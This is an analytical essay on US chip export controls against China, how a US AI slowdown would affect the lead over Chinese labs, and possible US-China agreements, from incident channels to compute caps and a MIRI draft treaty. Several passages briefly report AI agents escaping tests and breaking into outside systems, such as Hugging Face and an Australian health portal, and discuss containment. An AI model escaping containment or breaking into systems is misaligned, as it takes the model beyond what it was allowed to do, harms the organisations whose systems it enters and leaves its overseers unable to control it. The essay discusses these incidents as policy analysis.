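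The shortage also makes computing power more expensive in China. If Nvidia had passed the full H200 tariff on to its customers, a Chinese laboratory would have got a fifth fewer chips for its money. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that would delay the laboratory by about one month. Even if the price doubled, the delay would be only about three months, so a higher price matters much less than being unable to buy chips in large numbers.

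### Where the shortage hurts

Controls rarely prevent a country from completing one large training run. If China has 10% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, it has about 1.7 million. A run on 10,000 of them would use 0.6% of China's total. A government that wanted to train only one model could find those chips even under much stricter controls.

The shortage matters more for everything else developers do with chips than for a single training run. Suppose a follower has 50,000 chips and a leader has 800,000, or 16 times as many. If each uses 20,000 for a training run of the same size, the follower has 30,000 left for experiments, customers and agents, and the leader has 780,000, or 26 times as many.

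Anthropic argues that this advantage compounds as the extra experiments produce better methods. A chip shortage also limits how many customers a developer can serve, and therefore how much it can earn and spend on new chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The chip shortage is only part of the reason, since Chinese companies also give away many of their models.

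Chip controls therefore do more to limit the scale of misuse, such as the size of a hacking campaign, than to stop a state from getting a dangerous model.

Individual companies are more exposed than the country as a whole. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models, preferably abroad, so losing foreign access would directly affect its main training runs. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

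### The postponed models of late 2026

The most direct evidence of delay comes from the same Reuters report of 26 November. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so. One source expected the new rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and a source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

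The chip rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was not ready in November, since the rule was only a week old and existing suppliers still had time to apply for licences. The source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. The rule may well delay the model further, but that was a forecast by someone inside the industry.

It is also unclear whether a mid-2027 release of Kimi K4 would be late. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If K4 is the next release in that six-month series, it would be about six months late. But K2 and K3 came out a year apart, so another year's wait for K4 would be normal.

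If Moonshot did release models half as often, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag would therefore grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. China's overall gap would grow by less if another Chinese company released a good model in the meantime.

The evidence that the rule changed companies' behaviour is stronger. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Business Times reports. It also looked for capacity in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on renting would greatly affect the large pre-training runs for flagship models, while defences against distillation would sooner affect the smaller updates between those models.

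### Estimating the effect without a comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best US models on average. That gap is consistent with a supporter's argument that China would have caught up without the controls, and with a critic's argument that the controls never pushed it further back.

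How long the controls delay Chinese laboratories depends largely on how many chips those laboratories would have bought without them. Suppose they now have a sixteenth of the leading American laboratories' compute. If they would have had a quarter under free trade, the basic delay formula gives a delay of about six and a half months. If they could have afforded only an eighth, the delay is about three months. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, which suggests that a lack of money would have limited their purchases even in an open market.

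China's own import limits also make the effect of American controls harder to measure. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have added about a third to a stock of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough to save roughly six weeks. China's limits would have caused that delay, but an analyst comparing Chinese and American compute would probably attribute it to American controls. The number of waiting chips is also uncertain. If all of them had been part of the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, which is implausibly cheap, so Nvidia must have sold most of them at another time or not yet counted them as revenue.

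The new rule could make the effect easier to measure. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on overseas data centres, according to Triolo, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt their systems to its chips. If controls matter, Moonshot's and Alibaba's large training runs should slow down more than Zhipu's and DeepSeek's after February 2027. The comparison might understate the effect, because companies that lose overseas access would compete for chips inside China, leaving fewer for everyone else.

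Several kinds of data would help with this. The price of renting the same chip inside and outside China would show how severe the shortage is. Developers could publish the FLOP and types of chip behind each model, and how they divide their compute between training, experiments and customers. For Chan, the real benchmark from now on is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Analysts also need a consistent count of each side's total compute. A study cited by Anthropic estimates that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its restrictions, while others say it already has 16 times as much.

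### Whether controls backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's long-serving chief executive, has argued for years that controls give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. He called conceding it "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia gains from selling there, but some evidence supports his argument. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, and in 2025 Chinese chipmakers and AI developers formed an alliance to make their products work together.

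Anthropic, which would profit if its Chinese competitors were delayed, replies that Beijing was investing heavily in domestic chips years before the controls, through programmes such as Made in China 2025. In 2025 and 2026 Beijing refused American chips it could have had, which suggests that it wants its own industry whatever Washington allows it to buy. The refusal is not conclusive, because by then three years of controls had given Beijing a reason to distrust American suppliers.

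Huawei's output could grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled in 2027 while Huawei's share fell from 4% to 2%, Huawei's output would still grow by half. A falling share is therefore more reassuring about relative power than about a threshold danger. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. If he is right, controls delay China somewhat now and may be less effective in the 2030s. How much less effective depends mostly on whether China can obtain or replace the equipment that makes advanced chips and memory.

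Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company claims, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, the controls have held Zhipu back less than one would expect from its number of chips. But Zhipu would presumably do better with more chips. Chinese experts quoted in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state-run Global Times, go further and say that the restrictions will not stop China's steady progress in AI.

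Controls also hurt states that aren't rivals. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval. Governments that cannot count on American supply have more reason to buy from Huawei once it has chips to spare.

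The most important objection for anyone hoping for an agreement is that controls make a rival less willing to negotiate. China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule economic coercion. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Officials were about to hold their first dialogue on AI safety, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect it.

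Two days after Beijing's protest, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, by China's account, they pledged more cooperation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought the rule gave Beijing a reason to negotiate, because Beijing needed to stop further controls. Anthropic makes the related argument that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

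A general pledge is easy to make, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. The summit shows that the two governments can keep talking through a new round of controls, but it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own computing power while the United States was trying to reduce that power anyway. The United States could offer to loosen the controls as part of a deal, and Trump has already suggested selling China Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. But Beijing would have little reason to make concessions for access that it expected the next administration to withdraw, or that it had decided to do without.

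## Estimating what happens if the leader slows down

A government that wants more time to make AI safe can also slow its own companies. The usual objection is that China would keep going and take the lead. Whether and how soon that happened would depend on what the leader gave up and how much of China's speed comes from following it.

### The objection at its strongest

Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to slow down, raises this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he also says that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. On public tests that lead is six or seven months, so by his reasoning the United States could not gain even a year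 by slowing down on its own.

If American progress fell to half its usual pace and Chinese progress did not change, the lead would shrink by half a month each month. A lead of six and a half months would be gone after 13 months.

Losing the lead could also make AI more dangerous. The new leader would be China, whose models have had weaker safeguards and whose companies usually publish the weights. Even before China overtook the United States, a shrinking lead would pressure American companies to take risks. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, argued that the risks are greatest in a tight race, and the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives the same result.

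All of this assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If that assumption is wrong, the consequences depend on how the leader slows down.

### Giving up part of the compute

The leader could move some of its chips from frontier development to safety research or to serving customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a shift of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, to be made if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold that officials set in advance.

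The top American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute would by itself be worth about 13 months. If they gave up half their compute, the ratio would be eight and the lead would be

13 months × ln 8 / ln 16 = 9.75 months

Each further halving would cost another 3.25 months. The laboratories would have to give up fifteen-sixteenths of their compute to lose the whole lead.

The result is less comfortable once it includes copying, which has reduced the actual lead to about six and a half months, the same as if the US had only four times China's compute and there were no copying. If copying kept multiplying China's effective compute by the same amount, halving American compute would reduce this effective ratio from four to two and the lead to 3.25 months. If copying instead always recovered half of the compute lead, just under five months would remain. Halving American compute would therefore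 shorten the actual lead by between a quarter and a half.

Tighter chip controls could make up for much of this. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth. Losing both would add nearly three months to China's delay. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, since Chinese companies have stockpiles and might rent chips in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

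The leader would still own the chips it had reassigned, so it could return them to frontier development if the follower came too close. Running the experiments it had missed would take longer.

### Stopping the growth of compute

Suppose instead that the leader keeps using all its chips for frontier development but adds no more. Methods continue to improve equally on both sides, and China's compute still grows fivefold a year. If effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year, the lead would shrink by about 0.63 months every month (ln 5 / ln 13).

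The table measures the lead as the time China would need to reach the leader's current level.

| Months after the leader's compute stops growing | Lead if China relies on its own compute | Lead if China also copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 5.5 | level |
| 18 | 1.7 | level |
| 21 | overtaken | overtaken |

With copying, China catches up after about ten months instead of 21. Passing the leader is harder, because a developer can't copy a model that nobody has built. Ámbito's *China depende cada vez más de copiar la inteligencia artificial estadounidense* compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who never overtakes the boat and slows down when the boat does. The last column therefore assumes that China stays level with the leader until it has enough compute of its own to go further. If China could keep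 up its usual pace with nothing better to copy, it would take the lead in the eleventh month.

The evidence is mixed on how much Chinese companies depend on American ones. AI Under Heaven reports that Chinese equivalents of new American models and features tend to appear four to six months later, and that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek might now be working on self-driving cars. That would mean Chinese companies get direction as well as data from American ones. An industry source blamed the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 partly on defences against distillation, which suggests that at least one company can't keep its usual pace without copying. But Moonshot attributes the improvements in Kimi K3 to its own changes to the model's architecture.

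China's supply of chips matters even more here than in the previous case. If controls limited its compute to doubling each year, catching up would take two years with copying and four years without it.

A complete halt would use up the lead faster. If China kept its usual pace, the lead would shrink by a month every month, and China would overtake after six and a half months. It would take 13 months if it had to rely on its own compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

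### Building as before but releasing later

The leader could also keep improving its models at full speed but release them later. Suppose a leader releases every model as soon as it is ready, and two followers are each six months behind. One follower only copies public models, while the other works entirely alone. The leader then starts holding each model back for six months.

The copier still needs six months to match a model after its release, so its lag behind the leader's internal models has doubled to 12 months. The independent follower is still six months behind those internal models, though its own are now as good as the leader's public ones.

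ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about China, which falls somewhere between these extremes. If following the leader gives Chinese laboratories about six months of progress, holding models back for another six months deprives them of roughly that much new material. Rankings of public models would then be a poor guide, because they would show no change for the copier and would show the independent follower catching up completely, although its position had not changed.

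The leader would earn less from its models if it waited. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese ones. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a longer wait could give a single company a large advantage over everyone else in hacking or persuasion. Waiting also would not prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents running on unreleased models.

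### ChinaTalk's estimate and where it could fail

ChinaTalk considered these effects together in December 2026. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American progress. It expects limits on compute or on automated research to reduce the American lead considerably but probably not eliminate it, and delaying releases to preserve the lead or even widen it. It concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

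The estimate assumes a 16-fold advantage in compute, a stable relationship between compute and capability, and a large benefit from distillation, inferred from a few experiments. The leader also cannot count on having the full 13 to 14 months for a slowdown, because if American companies gave up compute but kept releasing models, Chinese laboratories could go on copying them.

Theft would do the most damage to a policy of releasing models later. Stealing an unreleased model would cancel the benefit of the delay, and a longer delay gives thieves more time. Fist and colleagues expect companies' internal models to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as AI automates more research.

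China might also invent more by itself. By the delay formula, a secret training method four times as efficient as the leader's would gain it six and a half months. Qian doubts that China will attract enough talent from abroad to matter during a slowdown, noting that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. That figure leaves out graduates who never leave China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the best are staying. But the AI Futures Project finds that ideas leak in both directions, so a secret method might not stay secret for long.

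Automated research is a more serious difficulty, especially if the United States limits it and China doesn't. China would first need a model good enough to do the research, which it might have six or seven months after the United States did. If Chinese progress then doubled while American progress kept its usual pace, the lead would disappear in another six and a half months. The United States could therefore limit automated research for about 13 months before China caught up. China may have too few chips to run the automated researchers needed to double its progress, but nobody has good evidence either way. Fist and Khan cite a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

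ChinaTalk's argument also weakens as a slowdown gets longer. The AI Futures Project thinks that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if controls remain leaky, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly. The advantage in chips can therefore support a slowdown of several months but not one of ten years. Much lighter measures may hardly affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that safety rules would have too little effect to matter against a compute advantage worth one to two years.

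### How large a lead would be enough

Even a correct estimate might not persuade anyone. Qian argues that Americans judge the race by much more than the quality of models, and she lists six supposed Chinese advantages that sustain the fear of losing: talent, electricity, data, commercialisation, use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn that electricity into computing power. If people feel threatened by such advantages, a longer lead on tests won't reassure them, and they can always argue that the United States should get ahead before it slows down.

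Amodei's position is open to this criticism because he wants the largest possible lead without saying how large would be enough. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover, by how much and for how long. Commercial interests also keep these questions unresolved. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that "every month counts", yet 80,000 Hours reports that he also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad.

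Qian's evidence comes partly from conversations on one trip to Washington, so it can't prove that no lead would ever be enough. A government could test her claim by setting a minimum lead in advance. For example, it could let its companies slow down until their lead fell to three months, then let them speed up again. But estimates of the lead already differ by several months, so officials would argue over whether it had fallen that far.

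### Slowing down only together

If no lead feels safe, both countries could instead slow down at once. According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues warn that rules on American companies alone could put them at a disadvantage. But they also think each country would be strongly tempted to break an agreement, and the technology for checking compliance is immature, with barely 50 people in the world working on it by some optimistic counts.

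In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, and the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei's plan combined pacing with restrictions on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two governments have since begun to talk about AI safety, but a leader that waits for a full agreement may never slow down.

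### When a dangerous capability first appears

Who leads is a separate question from when a dangerous capability first exists anywhere. The table considers a capability that the leader would normally reach in 12 months and China six and a half months later. The lower figure in each range assumes that China keeps its usual pace whatever the leader does, and the higher figure assumes that China's progress depends heavily on the leader.

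| Policy | First appears anywhere | Reaches China |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 months, in the US | 18.5 months |
| US halves its compute | 15 months, in the US | 18.5 to 22 months |
| US compute stops growing | 18.5 to 25 months, in China | 18.5 to 25 months |
| US holds models back six months longer | 12 months, inside US laboratories | 18.5 to 24.5 months |
| Both countries progress at half speed | 24 months, in the US | 37 months |

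Halving American compute delays the capability by only about three months. If China keeps its pace, the gap between the capability's appearance in the United States and its arrival in China also shrinks, from six and a half months to just over three. This is a poor trade-off for cybersecurity, where defenders use the leader's model during that gap to find and fix flaws, but a better one for loss of control, where researchers need the time before anyone builds the system.

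Stopping the growth of American compute would delay the capability by six and a half to 13 months, but China would then get it first. With a complete American halt, the capability would arrive on the same dates. It is therefore almost impossible for a country acting alone to gain Amodei's extra year or two. If both countries moved at half speed, they would gain a year and the United States would stay ahead.

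Withholding models from release does not delay when the capability first exists, though it could delay when others get it. States far behind the United States and China would probably get the capability by downloading an open-weight model, so when they get it depends mostly on when a Chinese company can build such a model and whether it publishes the weights.

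## Choosing what rival states agree to limit

A country that slows AI development on its own can hardly gain a year before its rival catches up. Rivals could gain more time by slowing down together, but that would be among the hardest things for them to agree on. Governments can start with easier promises. The table lists five kinds of agreement, from least to most demanding.

| Agreement | What each side promises | Main dangers it reduces | What the other side has to check | Main costs |
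|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | To report serious AI accidents quickly | A crisis caused by a misunderstanding | Very little | Admitting failures |
| Shared testing practice | To explain how it tests for dangerous abilities | Misuse and loss of control | Nothing | Possibly helping a rival build what it tests for |
| Secure-system agreement | To keep advanced AI in protected, declared facilities | Misuse by outsiders, loss of control | Security and use of those facilities | Inspectors close to secrets, no open weights for the best models |
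| Compute cap | To stay below a limit on training runs or chips | All three dangers, by delaying them | Where large groups of chips are and what they do | Slower progress |
| Halt | To train no better general models | Loss of control above all | Chips, training and research | Lost benefits, strict controls on research |

By the end of 2026, the United States and China had agreed to create an incident channel and to talk about AI risks, but not to any limits on compute.

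### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. In mid-2026 the statement on nuclear weapons was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

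Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which Beijing announced as a formal result of the summit. Washington at first issued no statement of its own.

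The September summit in Washington produced more detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China was vaguer, saying that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

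Bessent added testing to the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this very important, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements from the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that the two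 countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and Xinhua's sentence, which does not mention the military.

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major" operations, which would be a much narrower promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved, but only to approve them.

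Both governments have also spoken against slowing down. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" in September, after Amodei called for pacing AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* reports that he told Fox News the same week that he and Xi both wanted "reasonable rules" for safety. Those might include rules on testing or security, but they probably wouldn't include a cap on compute.

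China's refusal was less direct. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and he called for its "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He did not say that China would never slow down, so Beijing has a little more room than Trump to change its position. Chinese AI experts rejected a slowdown more plainly in December (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, 2026), but they do not speak for the government.

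### Warning each other about accidents

An incident channel is meant to stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that the US government had sent it. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help the power company contain the agent.

It is unclear which incidents either government would report, and experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, the consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Australia has said that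 an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal there, which would not meet Triolo's threshold because it happened in a third country.

Triolo says both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for sharing them and assign technical staff to the channel. Neither government could easily tell whether the other was reporting everything. A government whose AI had damaged its rival's systems would still have a good reason to report it, since the rival would probably notice the damage anyway. It would have much less reason to report an accident confined to its own laboratories, although other developers might learn the most from such accidents.

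### Improving safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would take the precautions it considered necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. Experts from both countries would meet to compare methods, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control.

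This doesn't require trust. An American official can't take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is testing for some danger, but a detailed conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Without such conversations, Sheehan expects each government to assume the other is racing ahead recklessly. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, however, knowing a rival's capability could make the race more dangerous, so the two sides might do better to share their testing methods than their models' scores.

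The main risk is that a method of testing for a capability can help a rival build it. Sheehan would share a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, but the example shows how far he wants the gain in safety to exceed the gain in capability.

Sheehan also insists that the United States should not loosen chip controls in return for safety measures, because a country that took precautions only as a concession would take them half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and would keep export controls, open-weight policy and access to American models off the agenda. They would start with a short list of technical problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

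Even this modest exchange needs the right people. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the American delegation in Geneva consisted of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade disputes. But Asia Society says that neither delegation had enough technical capacity behind it, and describes an "expertise-authority gap" in each country. CAISI, for example, knows more than any other American agency about testing frontier models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. China has many agencies with an interest in AI, but none clearly has the authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

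This gap is a bigger problem for stricter agreements. An American order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A government that cannot make its companies submit to a test would need new laws before it could promise a rival that they will obey a compute cap.

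### Keeping advanced AI on secure systems

Triolo has suggested that the two governments define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too ambitious for the next phase of talks. A secure-system agreement would go further by turning several of those red lines into duties that the other side could check.

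The term is a working label for a deal under which each state keeps its advanced AI on systems whose security and use the other can check. Both sides could go on building better models, but they would accept four duties:

- They would protect the weights of advanced models from theft, including by their own staff.
- They would keep these models from criminal and terrorist groups, by screening users and by not publishing weights above an agreed level of danger.
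- They would test and run agents in environments that the agents cannot leave, with a reliable way to stop them.
- They would run advanced AI only in facilities that they had declared to each other.

The parties would have to define "advanced". A threshold for training compute is easy to write into a treaty, but distillation can produce a capable model with little compute, and some specialised biological models need very little. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly, but they take longer, and the two sides would have to agree on them. One workable rule would be to use compute and a list of sensitive fields, such as virus design, to decide which models need testing. The test results would then determine which models need protection.

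Both governments have said they want to keep outsiders from misusing AI, so the duty to keep models from criminals and terrorists has the strongest political basis. But it conflicts with Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models' weights, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open-weight models as an attempt to make its companies less competitive. The US government encourages open-weight models too. A possible compromise is for developers to restrict each model to defenders for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and then publish the weights. That would help much more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

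Protecting weights from theft is in each country's own interest, but both would benefit from a formal promise to do it, because a model stolen in one country can harm people in the other. However, each side's most capable thief is probably the other side, so an American company would be reluctant to show Chinese inspectors how it guards its weights.

The duty to contain agents addresses the kind of accident that happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. It would have to apply to models that companies use only internally, since both companies' agents escaped during tests. Neither the American order nor China's rules on public AI services would currently enforce the duty for those models.

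Requiring states to declare their facilities would make the other duties easier to check. Each state would list the data centres that run its advanced AI, and if inspectors found an advanced model running anywhere else, that would be a violation whatever the model was doing. Armed forces would resist this rule the most, because the list would show an enemy which data centres to attack. If both sides exempted military systems, the agreement would do little about the AI most likely to set off a crisis between them. A state such as Malaysia, where companies from other countries rent computing power, would also have to consent to inspections on its territory.

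A state could comply with a secure-system agreement and still use its own models to attack someone. The agreement also would not slow development, so it would protect against loss of control only as long as containment still worked on the latest models.

### Capping compute

A compute cap would slow development itself. It could limit the size of each training run or the number of chips. If it limits only training runs, companies can still run as many copies of their existing models as they like. A limit on chips would also restrict copies and experiments, but each side would need a nearly complete count of the other's chips.

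If the United States and China agreed that nobody would exceed today's largest training run, models would still improve because methods would. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of how fast compute has grown and methods have improved, a capability that the leader would otherwise reach in 12 months would take between 23 and 30 months. The cap would therefore add about 11 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

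An equal cap on training runs would favour the country that is behind. American companies would hit the limit immediately, while Chinese companies could keep growing until they reached it. If Chinese companies started with a sixteenth of the compute and increased it fivefold a year, they would catch up in about 21 months, or sooner if they pooled their chips or copied American models. The United States would still have far more chips for running models. If each side instead froze its training runs at their current size, the American lead would last, but China would have to accept staying behind. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants an agreement that would place "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. It is hard to see why China would sign an agreement that was noticeably stricter on its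 own companies.

Sheehan's advice to keep chip controls out of the talks makes sense if the talks are about testing methods. It could not work for talks about a compute cap, because chip controls and a cap both limit how much computing power China can use. Beijing would want to know whether it could still buy enough chips to reach the cap.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal goes beyond a slowdown. In November 2025, four researchers on MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a long commentary. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which the researchers think might take decades.

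The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The draft's main limits apply to the total compute used in a training run. The last two columns of the table show how long 10,000 chips and 16 chips would take to reach the upper limit of each band, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

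| Size of training run | Rule | 10,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 3 days | 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | – | – |

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many universities and ordinary companies. The limit is about 47 times lower than the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad. A group that stayed just within it could exceed 10²² FLOP without permission in less than three weeks, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

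These limits are well below the frontier. The draft would have prohibited training DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times as much compute as it allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times as much. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider setting a limit too high far worse than setting it too low.

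They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Otherwise, governments would have to control both how people use that model and who can train another. It is partly too late to do this for cyberattacks, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3. A treaty signed now could only prevent better models.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. The next table shows how their two main limits would have to fall to keep that capability out of reach.

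| Years after signing | Training limit (FLOP) | Cluster limit (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

After about two and a half years, the cluster limit would be a single chip, and eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

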